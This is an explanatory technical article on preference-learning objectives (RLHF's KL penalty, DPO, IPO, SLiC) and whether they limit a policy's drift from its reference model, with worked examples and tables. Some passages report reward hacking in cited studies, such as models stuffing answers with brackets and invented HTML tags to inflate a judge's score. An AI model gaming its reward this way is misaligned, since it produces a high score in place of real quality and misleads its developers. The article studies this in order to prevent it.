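# Preference-learning objectives that limit how far a model moves from its reference model

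## What preference fine-tuning is and why a frozen reference model is used

Preference fine-tuning adjusts how a language model answers, using judgments about which of two responses to the same prompt is better. It comes late in training, after developers have trained the model to predict text from a very large corpus and then to imitate examples of good answers.

Most methods for this stage involve two models. One is the policy, which is the model being trained. The term comes from reinforcement learning and here means a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The other is the reference model, usually a frozen copy of the policy from the start of training. Many objectives score a response by how much more probable it is under the policy than under the reference model, then apply a function that flattens out or has a finite target. The central question here is whether such an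 objective keeps the two models close together, as one might expect.

### The probability of a whole response

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the prompt and the tokens so far. The probability of a complete response is the product of these, as Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, wrote it in an early application of human comparisons to language models. Products of hundreds of small numbers are awkward, so practitioners take logarithms and add. For a prompt x and a response y with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on:

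log π(y | x) = log π(y₁ | x) + log π(y₂ | x, y₁) + …

Here π is the policy, and log-probabilities use the natural logarithm, so they are measured in nats. If a response has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, its probability is 0.01 and its log-probability is −4.6 nats. A response of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.5, has a log-probability of −139 nats. Any particular long response is therefore very improbable, and the useful information is in the differences between log-probabilities. An increase of one nat multiplies the probability by about 2.7.

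Supervised fine-tuning, the stage before preference fine-tuning, raises the log-probability of written answers. Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that it uses the same next-token loss as the original training, but leaves out the prompt's tokens so that the model learns to produce answers rather than prompts. This changes the model's behaviour greatly. When asked for the capital of France, a model without this stage may continue with more questions about capitals, while a fine-tuned model names Paris. The fine-tuned model usually becomes both the initial policy and the reference model, so the two are identical when preference training begins.

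### Preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry model

A preference pair consists of a prompt and two responses: the one a judge preferred, called the chosen response, and the other, called the rejected response. The judge may be a person or another model. The rejected response gives the model an example of what to avoid, whereas supervised fine-tuning supplies only examples to imitate.

Researchers chose comparisons over ratings for practical reasons. Ziegler and colleagues first asked people to score texts from 1 to 10, but found that the scores drifted as the model changed and that two good labellers could use the scale quite differently. Comparisons are noisy too. When the researchers themselves picked the best of four texts, any two of them agreed about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent by chance.

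The Bradley–Terry model is the standard way to turn noisy choices into scores. It supposes that each response has a score r, and that the probability of one response beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(chosen beats rejected) = σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and passes through one half at zero. If two responses have scores of 2 and 1, the model predicts that a judge prefers the higher-scoring one 73 per cent of the time. Scores of 102 and 101 also differ by 1, so they give the same prediction. A difference of 3 gives 95 per cent and a difference of 6 gives 99.8 per cent, but no finite difference gives 100 per cent.

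A reward model is a language model modified to output a single number, the score r. Training minimises the loss −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over the preference pairs. The loss is 0.31 when the chosen response scores 1 higher than the rejected one and 0.05 when it scores 3 higher, so a pair the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin has little further influence on training.

### Expected reward minus a penalty

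In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring responses more probable. The objective has two terms:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The objective has two terms. The first is the average score of the responses the policy generates, and the second is a penalty on the policy's distance from the reference model π_ref. The penalty is based on the log-ratio, which is the logarithm of the ratio of a response's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence is the average log-ratio over responses sampled from the policy.

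A case with two possible responses shows the arithmetic. The reference model gives A and B a probability of 0.5 each, and training moves the policy to 0.9 and 0.1. The log-ratios are log(0.9/0.5) = 0.588 for A and log(0.1/0.5) = −1.609 for B. Weighted by the policy's own probabilities, they give

0.9 × 0.588 + 0.1 × (−1.609) = 0.37 nats.

Swapping the two models gives 0.51, so the divergence is not a distance in the strict sense. It grows fastest where the policy puts probability on responses that are very unlikely under the reference model. A real model has too many possible responses to sum over, so implementations sample responses from the policy and average the difference in log-probability between the two models. The reference model stays frozen because, if it were updated along with the policy, the divergence would measure only how far the policy had moved since the reference model's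 last update.

Now suppose A has a reward of 1 and B a reward of 0. Staying at the reference model scores 0.5 with no penalty. Moving to probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 scores 0.9 minus β times 0.37, which is 0.86 at β = 0.1 and 0.53 at β = 1. At β = 2 it is 0.16, so a smaller move would score higher.

From here on, β is the coefficient on the penalty, so a larger β means a tighter constraint. Lambert uses β this way, as do Ziegler and colleagues. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) calls this coefficient τ. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) instead multiplies the divergence by 1/β, so a β of 10 there is a β of 0.1 here.

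### Why the penalty exists

A reward model is estimated from a limited set of responses, most of them generated by the reference model or something like it. Its scores may mean little for responses that are very different from these. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, describe the resulting overoptimisation, in which the policy drifts towards responses that the reward model scores inaccurately, and true quality falls while the score keeps rising.

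Even with a perfect reward model, without a penalty the optimal policy would put all its probability on the highest-scoring response to each prompt. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) treats the penalty as protection against this collapse and interprets the whole objective as Bayesian inference, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as evidence. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, also treats the reference model as a prior on language.

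Ziegler and colleagues trained a model to continue passages from novels with positive sentiment, using an automatic sentiment classifier as the reward. Without the penalty for moving away from the reference model, it produced strings such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". In the same project, staying close to the reference model preserved fluency but could not make up for a wrong reward. A bug reversed the reward, but training still pulled the model towards natural language. Labellers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model learned to write nothing else.

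*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) reports more recent measurements from small Qwen 2.5 models trained with and without a KL penalty. The chat figures in the table are win rates against reference answers, and the mathematics figures are accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems.

| Task and source of reward | Model size | Before | No penalty | KL penalty |
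|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, learned reward model | 1.5B | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% |
| Chat, learned reward model | 3B | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% |
| Mathematics, language-model judge | 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% |
| Mathematics, rule-based check | 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% |
| Mathematics, rule-based check | 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% |

The starkest result is in the third row, where training without the penalty drove accuracy almost to zero even though the judge had the correct answer. In runs like this, the researchers saw models fill their answers with brackets and invented HTML tags, which raised the judge's score. Where a fixed rule checked the answer, the penalty made no real difference to the larger model, and the smaller one did eight points worse with it. This fits both the unreliable-reward explanation and current practice. Some recent model developers have dropped the penalty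 for rule-based rewards, while Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations still include it as of 2026. The paper's own alternative, which penalises large gradients without limiting distance from the reference model, beat the KL penalty in all five rows.

### The reference model and the reference point

Unlike the reference model, a reference point is a number, the baseline above which a single response counts as a gain and below which it counts as a loss. The term comes from prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people judge uncertain outcomes. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced it to preference fine-tuning, with a method that learns from responses marked good or bad one at a time.

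Suppose the policy makes a response about 20 times as probable as the reference model does, which is a log-ratio of 3 nats. The response still counts as a loss if the reference point is 5 nats. Changing the reference point moves the line between gain and loss without changing the log-ratio, which depends on the policy and the reference model.

### Three meanings of "bounded"

The implicit reward is the log-ratio multiplied by β, and can be interpreted as the score the policy assigns to a response. Objectives built on it are "bounded" in different senses, and papers do not always specify which.

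A bounded utility is a function of the implicit reward whose values stay within a fixed range. For example, the sigmoid stays between 0 and 1 however probable a response becomes, so beyond some point, moving further from the reference model barely increases the utility.

The gradient weight is the factor by which an objective scales the update from one example, so bounding it limits the update. For the loss −log σ(d), where d is the difference in scores, the gradient weight is 1 − σ(d). It is 0.27 when d is 1 and 0.05 when d is 3, and it never exceeds 1, even for a pair in badly the wrong order. The loss itself has no such limit, and is about 50 when d is −50. An objective can therefore have a bounded gradient weight without a bounded utility.

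A bounded divergence is a ceiling on KL(π ‖ π_ref). It concerns the two models as wholes and not any one example.

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) proves that the RLHF objective limits how far the best policy can diverge from the reference model if rewards are bounded. The best policy must do at least as well on the objective as the reference model, whose penalty is zero, so β times the best policy's divergence cannot exceed its gain in expected reward. If all rewards lie between −R and R, that gain is at most 2R. The divergence is then at most 2R/β, or 20 nats for R = 1 and β = 0.1.

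This holds for the policy that maximises the objective, but real runs stop before reaching it. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences. For some experiments they therefore set a target divergence, such as 6 or 10 nats, and adjusted β by up to 2 per cent per update to hold it.

The ceiling also disappears if R is infinite. When one response wins every recorded comparison, the Bradley–Terry model fits the data only with an infinite difference in scores, and Azar and colleagues show that the best policy then gives the losing response zero probability whatever the value of β. Such unanimous records are common when each prompt has only a few comparisons. A separately trained reward model keeps the scores finite, so the penalty still has some effect. Methods that skip the reward model lose that safeguard, which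 is why Azar and colleagues argued for bounded functions of the preference.

Bounding the utility or the gradient weight does not bound the policy's divergence from the reference model. A flat utility removes the incentive to move further but adds no penalty for doing so. Even if each update is limited, thousands of them can add up to a large change. A loss on preference pairs also depends only on the probabilities of the responses in those pairs, while the divergence is an average over the responses the policy now generates.

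Song and colleagues proved this last point using a case with three responses. In a simplified version, the reference model gives A and B a probability of 0.5 each and C zero, and the dataset compares only A and B. If the policy drifts to 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, the log-ratios of A and B both fall by about 0.1. Their difference is still zero, so any loss that depends only on that difference keeps the value it had before training. The divergence, however, is infinite, because the policy now gives some probability to a response that had none under the reference model. A real language model gives every sequence some probability, so infinity is the limiting case. If the reference model gave C a probability of e^(−50), the divergence would be 4.7 nats, and the loss would still not change. The proof covers direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs without a separate reward model,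 and the related method IPO, which has a finite target.

Song and colleagues also measured the gap. They used DPO to train two models, of 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters, to summarise Reddit posts in at most 53 tokens. The divergences were 45 and 69 nats, or at least 0.85 nats per token. Adding an explicit KL penalty, computed on fresh samples from the policy, cut them to 27 and 49 nats and slightly raised the share of summaries that GPT-4 preferred. These results cover one loss on one dataset, and DPO's loss has a bounded gradient weight but no finite target. Experiments are needed to determine whether objectives with a flatter utility or a finite target hold the policy closer in practice.

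## From a divergence penalty to a loss on log-probability ratios

*Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO; Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) derives a loss from the penalised objective, which is expected reward minus β times the KL divergence. Developers can minimise this loss on recorded preference pairs, without a reward model or sampling from the policy during training. The derivation is exact under its assumptions, which determine how much of the original penalty remains in the loss.

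### The best policy reweights the reference model

Fix a prompt x and a reward r, and let the policy be any probability distribution over responses. The policy that maximises expected reward minus the penalty is then

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Each response's reference probability is multiplied by exp(r/β), where r is the response's reward. Dividing by Z(x), the sum of these products over all possible responses, makes the probabilities add up to 1.

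To see why this policy is the best one, rewrite the objective for an arbitrary policy π in terms of π*:

E[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term on the right does not depend on π. The second is zero when π equals π* and negative otherwise, so π* maximizes the objective.

In the earlier two-response case, with equal reference probabilities and rewards of 1 and 0, A's product at β = 1 is 0.5 × e = 1.36 and B's is 0.5. Z is their sum, 1.86, so the best policy gives A a probability of 0.73. That policy scores 0.62 on the objective, compared with 0.53 for a policy that gives A a probability of 0.9. The best probability for A is 0.62 at β = 2 and 0.99995 at β = 0.1.

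The formula was known before 2023, but it is hard to use directly because Z(x) sums over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^235 possible responses of 50 tokens. RLHF therefore approximates π* by trial and error, usually with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that updates the policy in small steps.

### Solving for the reward

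Rafailov and colleagues solved the same equation for the reward. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

The first term is the implicit reward, and the second depends only on the prompt. In the two-response case at β = 1, the implicit rewards are 0.38 for A and −0.62 for B. Adding β log Z = 0.62 to each gives the true rewards of 1 and 0.

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. Both rewards contain the same β log Z(x), so it cancels and nobody has to compute it:

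r(chosen) − r(rejected) = β · (log-ratio of chosen − log-ratio of rejected)

The cancellation loses no information about preferences. Two reward functions that differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt predict the same choices and have the same best policy. Rafailov and colleagues proved that every such family of reward functions has exactly one member of the form β log(π/π_ref), provided the reference model gives every response some probability. The paper's subtitle, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model", refers to this result.

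However, Z(x) was also the only term that involved all the other responses. Without it, the loss depends only on the probabilities of two responses, which is why the policy in the earlier three-response example could shift probability towards an unseen response without changing the loss.

### The loss and its gradient

The last step puts the policy being trained in place of the unknown π* and fits it to the recorded choices by maximum likelihood. For one pair, the DPO loss is

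L = −log σ(β · [log(π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)) − log(π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected))])

The four log-probabilities in the loss form two margins. The policy margin is the chosen response's log-probability minus the rejected one's under the policy, and the reference margin is the same difference under the reference model. The relative margin m is the policy margin minus the reference margin, and the loss is −log σ(βm).

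The derivative of −log σ(βm) with respect to m is −β · σ(−βm). The reference model's log-probabilities are constants, so m changes only through the policy, and the chain rule gives

∇L = −β · σ(−βm) · [∇ log π(chosen) − ∇ log π(rejected)]

Following this gradient downhill raises the chosen response's log-probability relative to the rejected one's. The factor σ(−βm), here called the sigmoid weight, is the probability that the implicit rewards assign to the wrong ordering. The full gradient weight is β times this, so it never exceeds β. (The paper's appendix swaps the two responses in this formula. The version in its main text is correct.)

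In an example with β = 0.1, the reference model assigns a log-probability of −40 to the chosen response and −38 to the rejected one, so the reference margin is −2.

| Stage of training | Chosen | Rejected | Policy margin | Relative margin | Loss | Sigmoid weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −40 | −38 | −2 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.5 |
| Later | −39 | −41 | 2 | 4 | 0.513 | 0.401 |
| Much later | −37 | −65 | 28 | 30 | 0.049 | 0.047 |

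At the start, the policy and the reference model are identical, so every pair has a relative margin of 0 and a loss of log 2, or 0.693. In the second row, the log-ratios are +1 and −3, and the implicit rewards are 0.1 and −0.3. The odds of the chosen response against the rejected one have grown by a factor of e⁴, about 55, but the sigmoid weight has fallen only from 0.5 to 0.401. The weight falls to half its starting value only at a relative margin of 11 nats, a 59,000-fold change in the odds, so with a typical β the policy can move a long way on a single pair before the update becomes small.

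The loss also depends only on the relative margin. Log-probabilities of −42 and −44 would give the same loss of 0.513 as −39 and −41, even though in the first case the chosen response would be less probable than at the start. This drop in the chosen response's probability is called likelihood displacement.

The fading weight still matters. Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with unlikelihood training, which raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one without this weighting. On summarisation prompts, unlikelihood training produced long strings of the word "when", which they attributed to lowering the probability of rejected responses without limit.

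### What the frozen model contributes

In the formula for the best policy, the reward modifies the reference model's distribution. In the loss, the reference model contributes two log-probabilities per pair, and only their difference, the reference margin, affects the result. The pair counts as unchanged when the policy margin equals the reference margin.

The reference model affects the size of the gradient update but not its direction. Suppose the policy's log-probabilities are −39 and −41, as in the second row of the table, but the reference model's are −38 and −40. The relative margin is now 0, and the sigmoid weight rises from 0.401 to 0.5. The bracketed part of the gradient is the same in both cases, so the update has no term that moves the policy back towards the reference model.

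The reference model's two log-probabilities never change during training because, as *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) points out, they depend only on the prompt and response, not on the policy. Developers can therefore run the frozen model over the dataset once, store its log-probabilities and remove it from memory. The code that Rafailov and colleagues published takes these values as a list of numbers. For 100,000 pairs, the list has 200,000 numbers and takes up less than a megabyte.

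RLHF can't use this shortcut for its KL penalty, because the policy writes new responses throughout training and the frozen model has to score each of them. The drawback for DPO is that the frozen model scores only responses collected beforehand, not those the policy has started to produce.

### The original experiments

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. These models are small by current standards, and the results are now mainly of historical interest.

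The first task was to continue film reviews with positive sentiment. An automatic classifier supplied both the preference labels and the true reward, so the researchers could plot reward against KL divergence. Across 22 training runs with various methods and settings, DPO reached the highest reward at every level of divergence. It beat PPO even when PPO had direct access to the classifier's scores.

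Conditions were favourable because the initial model had written the responses, there were six pairs for each of 25,000 prompts, and the labels contained no errors relative to the classifier. The plot also included policies from every hundredth training step, many from well before the end of a run. It shows that DPO gained reward with little divergence, but not that the loss by itself stops the policy at a low divergence. The divergences that Song and colleagues later measured suggest that it often does not.

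GPT-4 rated DPO's summaries of Reddit posts above human-written ones 61 per cent of the time, and PPO's 57 per cent of the time. Human judges preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's in 58 per cent of direct comparisons. On news articles, which neither model was trained on, DPO's summaries beat the articles' own summaries 36 per cent of the time, and PPO's did so 26 per cent of the time.

The third task was single-turn dialogue, using Anthropic's public dataset of 170,000 conversations. No fine-tuned starting model was available, so the researchers made a reference model by training on the chosen responses. DPO did about as well as or better than drawing 128 responses from that model and keeping the one a reward model scored highest. DPO's win rate dipped slightly late in training, and the researchers asked whether this was overoptimisation.

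### When the two objectives share an optimum

Rafailov and colleagues describe DPO as implicitly optimising the same objective as RLHF. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) similarly describes the KL constraint as "implicitly integrated" through the reference model. The mathematics shows only that, under certain conditions, the two objectives share the same best policy.

The original proof assumed that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Azar and colleagues showed that this is not necessary. If some set of finite rewards minimises the Bradley–Terry loss on the preferences, DPO has the same best policy as RLHF with those rewards.

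Every reward r has a best policy π_r, and the Bradley–Terry loss of r equals the DPO loss of π_r. Every policy is also the best policy for its own implicit reward. So if r has the lowest Bradley–Terry loss, π_r has the lowest DPO loss, because the implicit reward of any policy with a lower DPO loss would have a lower Bradley–Terry loss than r.

The condition fails for the unanimous comparisons discussed earlier, the case for which Azar and colleagues proposed IPO.

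A loss that has a minimiser can have more than one. Azar and colleagues give an example with three equally likely responses, where the data compare only the first two. Their loss fixes the ratio between the probabilities of those two but leaves the third response's probability free, and the same reasoning applies to DPO. In RLHF, the data have the same gap, but the reward model still scores the third response, and the penalty applies whenever the policy generates it.

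The equivalence also holds only at the optimum. Two policies with the same DPO loss can score very differently on the penalised objective, so a policy partway through DPO training may not balance reward and divergence well.

### Preferences that no set of scores can reproduce

If preferences do not follow the Bradley–Terry model, DPO can only approximate them. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) quantifies the resulting error.

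Write f(A, B) for the log-odds that judges prefer A to B. If each response has a single score, f(A, B) is the score of A minus the score of B. Going around any three responses, every score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so

f(A, B) + f(B, C) + f(C, A) = 0

Real preferences may not satisfy this. The table gives three cases, each with the same number of comparisons for every pair. The last column is the lowest loss achievable with scores minus the lowest loss achievable by any predictor.

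| Judges' preferences | Sum around the triangle | What the best scores predict | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B 70%, B over C 70%, A over C 84.5% | 0 | the same | 0 |
| A over B 70%, B over C 70%, A over C 70% | 0.85 | 64%, 64%, 76% | 0.008 |
| A over B 70%, B over C 70%, C over A 70% | 2.54 | 50% each | 0.082 |

The second row has a consistent ranking, with A first and C last, but still violates the condition. In the third row, the preferences form a cycle and the best-fitting scores are all equal, so the policy with the lowest DPO loss is the reference model.

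Wills and colleagues define their overall measure, triangle-curl, as the square of this sum, averaged over random triples of responses to the same prompt. It is zero exactly when the preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. They prove that the excess loss is at most the sum of two terms. The first reflects how well the network can approximate the best scores, and shrinks towards zero as the network grows. The second is triangle-curl divided by 24, which stays the same however large the network is.

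They also prove that the excess loss is at least δ²/6 times triangle-curl if the preference probabilities and the model's predictions all stay at least δ away from 0 and 1. For δ = 0.1, this lower bound is 1/25 of the triangle-curl term in the upper bound, so the theory shows that the excess loss has a floor but gives only a rough value for it. They leave estimating triangle-curl from real preference data to future work.

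To connect the loss to behaviour, the paper uses contextual preference accuracy, the share of comparisons in which the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the other's is higher under the policy than under the reference model. Unchanged ratios count as half. The shortfall from the best possible accuracy is at most the square root of twice the excess loss. For the cycle above, this bound is 0.41 and the actual shortfall is 0.2, since the unchanged policy scores 0.5 and the best possible predictor 0.7. In the second row, the actual shortfall is zero because the best scores still put every pair in the right order.

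A policy can have high accuracy in this sense and still favour the worse response. In the earlier example, log-probabilities of −39.5 for the chosen response and −38.5 for the rejected one would count as correct because the relative margin is 1, but the rejected response would still be 2.7 times as probable as the chosen one. Both responses can also lose probability while accuracy improves, and Wills and colleagues state explicitly that accuracy does not measure the quality of the model's output.

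This is true of both DPO and RLHF. A standard reward model also gives each response a single score, so the same floor applies to it, and the result of Azar and colleagues still holds.

### Policies that cannot express the reward

The derivation also assumed that the policy could be any distribution. A real network has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, so changing the probability of one response generally changes others too. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that this can make DPO and RLHF produce different policies even when preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, comparisons are unlimited and training finds the exact minimum.

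A restricted network can produce only some implicit rewards. DPO selects the one whose predicted preferences are closest to the true ones, weighting each pair of responses by the number of times it is compared in the data. DPO finds the same policy as RLHF if the true reward is among those the network can produce. Otherwise, the outcome depends on which pairs are in the data.

Their example has three responses with rewards 2, 3 and 1, and a policy with one parameter θ. The probabilities are proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, and the reference model has θ = 0. Raising the first response's probability relative to the third's therefore lowers the second's. If all comparisons are between the first and third responses, whose rewards differ by 1, DPO matches the preferences by setting θ to 1/β. This makes the second response less probable than it was under the reference model, even though it has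 the highest reward and appeared in none of the comparisons.

The proof covers large values of β, where the policy moves only slightly. Setting β = 1 makes the effect easier to see:

| Policy | Reward 2 | Reward 3 | Reward 1 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 2.00 |
| DPO, first and third compared | 66.5% | 9.0% | 24.5% | 1.85 |
| DPO, first and second compared | 18.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% | 2.20 |
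| Reward minus KL penalty | 9.1% | 66.4% | 24.5% | 2.42 |

The last row maximises the penalised objective over the same parameter, using the true rewards. With an accurate reward, this can never lower the average reward below the reference model's, because the parameter can always keep its reference value, but DPO has no such guarantee. Unlike the drift that Song and colleagues described, DPO's failure here does not require a response that the reference model almost never produces, since each response starts with a probability of one third.

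Gopalan and colleagues propose a modified loss, AuxDPO, which adds a trainable number to the implicit reward of each response in the dataset. A penalty steers these numbers towards values that would not change the RLHF solution, so they can account for the part of the reward that the policy cannot express. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions. Accuracy was 25.4 per cent before training, 27.1 per cent after DPO and 39.3 per cent after AuxDPO. When they trained on part of MMLU-Pro instead, the gap was smaller, with 46.6 per cent for DPO and 52.0 per cent for AuxDPO.

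These results support the method more clearly than the diagnosis. A free number for every response could also help by absorbing noisy labels, and the tests measure accuracy, not distance from the reference model. It is also unclear how much the restriction limits large models. The paper notes that preference datasets usually contain far fewer pairs than the network has parameters, so a large model may be able to fit nearly every recorded comparison. The restriction would then mainly affect how training on those pairs changes the probabilities of all the other responses.

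## How the shape of the loss decides where training on a pair stops

DPO's gradient weight shrinks as the relative margin grows but never reaches zero, so increasing the margin always lowers the loss, however far the policy has already moved on a pair. Other losses replace DPO's curve with one that becomes completely flat or turns upwards, so each pair has a margin beyond which further increases no longer lower the loss.

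### Three curves

The best-known alternatives to DPO are SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration) and IPO (identity preference optimisation). In the forms below, both losses depend on the policy only through the relative margin m, as DPO's does, so the slope of each loss with respect to m sets the gradient weight.

| Loss | Formula | Gradient weight | Margin where the push ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO (logistic) | log(1 + e^(−βm)) | β · σ(−βm) | none |
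| SLiC (hinge) | max(0, 1 − βm) | β up to the end, then 0 | 1/β |
| IPO (squared) | β · (m − 1/(2β))² | 1 − 2βm | 1/(2β) |

At β = 0.1, the loss stops pushing the two responses apart at 10 nats for SLiC and 5 nats for IPO. The next table gives the weights at that β as multiples of their value at the start of training, because multiplying a loss by a constant has much the same effect as changing the learning rate.

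| Relative margin (nats) | DPO | SLiC | IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 1.46 | 1 | 3 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.76 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.54 | 0 | −1 |
| 20 | 0.24 | 0 | −3 |
| 50 | 0.01 | 0 | −9 |

A negative weight reverses the update, so the chosen response loses probability relative to the rejected one. At a margin of 20 nats, training has multiplied the odds of the chosen response relative to the rejected one by 485 million. DPO's weight on the pair is then still about a quarter of its starting value, SLiC's is zero, and IPO's is negative, which reduces the margin.

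Papers scale the squared loss differently, so their settings are not directly comparable. Azar and colleagues write the target as 1/(2τ). *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2025) uses 1/(2β), as here. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses (βm − 1)², which has its minimum at m = 1/β, so a β of 0.2 in that formula gives the same target as 0.1 here.

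The hinge has also changed since it was introduced. According to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, the original SLiC loss was max(0, δ − policy margin), plus a term that raises the probability of a good response. It had no reference model, so a pair whose policy margin already exceeded δ received no gradient from the hinge. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo and colleagues, 2024) credits the version in the table to a later paper, which subtracted the reference margin from the policy margin. The difference starts at zero for every pair and must grow by the same amount before the hinge loss reaches zero.

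IPO's loss is unbounded, although IPO is often described as a bounded method. At a relative margin of −50 nats and β = 0.1, the IPO loss is 302 and the DPO loss is 5. IPO's gradient weight is also unbounded because it grows in proportion to the distance from the target. The target margin is bounded, as is the function of the preference probability from which Azar and colleagues derived it.

### A general objective with a function Ψ

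Azar and colleagues begin with an objective that replaces the reward with a function of how often one response beats another:

maximise E[Ψ(P(y beats y′))] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here y comes from the policy, and y′ comes from μ, the fixed distribution that generated the dataset's responses. The function Ψ (psi) can be any function that never decreases as the probability rises.

Setting Ψ(q) = log(q/(1 − q)), the log-odds, recovers the objective behind RLHF and DPO. If preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds that y beats y′ equal r(y) − r(y′). Averaging over y′ gives r(y) minus a constant, and the constant does not affect which policy is best.

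Log-odds give more weight to gains near certainty than to equal or larger gains near even odds, a weighting few people would choose deliberately. Raising a response's chance of winning from 50 to 60 per cent adds 0.41 to its score, while raising it from 99 to 99.9 per cent adds 2.3. At 100 per cent the score is infinite, so a unanimous record of preferences requires an infinite margin at any β.

The recorded preferences for a pair can be unanimous even when judges disagree. If judges prefer one response 80 per cent of the time, three independent comparisons will all favour it 51 per cent of the time, and a single comparison always gives a unanimous record.

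IPO sets Ψ(q) = q, so the first term of the objective is the probability that a response from the policy beats one from μ. As with RLHF, β times the best policy's divergence from the reference model cannot exceed the gain in the first term. If μ is the reference model, that term starts at 1/2 and can rise by at most 1/2, so the best policy's divergence is at most 1/(2β), or 5 nats at β = 0.1.

### How IPO arrives at its target margin

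The best policy for this objective has the same form as before, with the reward replaced by g(y), the average probability that y beats a response from μ. Taking the log of the ratio between two responses gives the relative margin that the best policy must have:

m*(y, y′) = (g(y) − g(y′)) / β

The squared difference between m and m* could serve as the training loss, but m* depends on average win rates, and a dataset contains only individual verdicts. Azar and colleagues show that the verdicts are enough. They replace g(y) − g(y′) with 1 if y won the comparison and 0 if it lost. This value is wrong for any single pair, but when y and y′ are drawn independently from μ, the errors cancel in the average and the total loss changes only by a constant.

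Each record can be read in two directions. With the chosen response first, the target is 1/β, and with the rejected response first, it is 0. Averaging the two squared errors gives

½ · [(m − 1/β)² + m²] = (m − 1/(2β))² + a constant,

so the target for each record is halfway between the two.

In the simplest test, two responses are equally likely under the reference model, and one always wins. If μ is also uniform, the winner is compared with itself half the time and with the loser half the time, so its average win rate is 3/4 and the loser's is 1/4. The difference is 1/2, the relative margin is 1/(2β), and the winner's probability is σ(0.5/β).

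| β | Target margin (nats) | Winner's probability, IPO | Winner's probability, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.51 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 0.993 | 1 |

With IPO, β controls how far the best policy moves, whereas DPO's best policy is the same in every row. But if β is too small, IPO limits the move very little. In the last row, a margin of 5 nats multiplies the odds by 148, which makes IPO's best policy almost as one-sided as DPO's.

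### The small experiments behind IPO

Azar and colleagues tested DPO and IPO on problems with no prompts and only three or four possible responses. In the three-response experiment, A beat B, B beat C and A beat C, once each. The policy had one free parameter per response, and they trained it with Adam for 18,000 steps, using ten random seeds. DPO put all the probability on A at every β they tried. IPO stayed close to the uniform reference when β was large, and the results hardly varied between seeds.

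The exact minimum of the IPO loss for these three records is easy to work out:

| β | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 34.5% | 33.3% | 32.2% |
| 1 | 44.8% | 32.1% | 23.0% |
| 0.1 | 96.4% | 3.4% | 0.1% |

If the gap between A and B and the gap between B and C both equal the target, the gap between A and C is twice the target. The total loss is lowest when the two smaller gaps are two thirds of the target and the gap between A and C is four thirds, so none of the three pairs ends at its target. At that point, the loss on A and C is still pushing them closer together. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) criticises IPO for using the same target for every pair. It strengthens the push on pairs whose responses differ little in quality and weakens it on pairs whose responses differ a lot.

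The four-response experiment used preferences that no ranking can reproduce. Each cell gives the probability that the row response beats the column response.

| | A | B | C | D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 99% | 25% | 25% | 49.75% |
| B | 1% | 50% | 75% | 25% | 37.75% |
| C | 75% | 25% | 50% | 25% | 43.75% |
| D | 75% | 75% | 75% | 50% | 68.75% |

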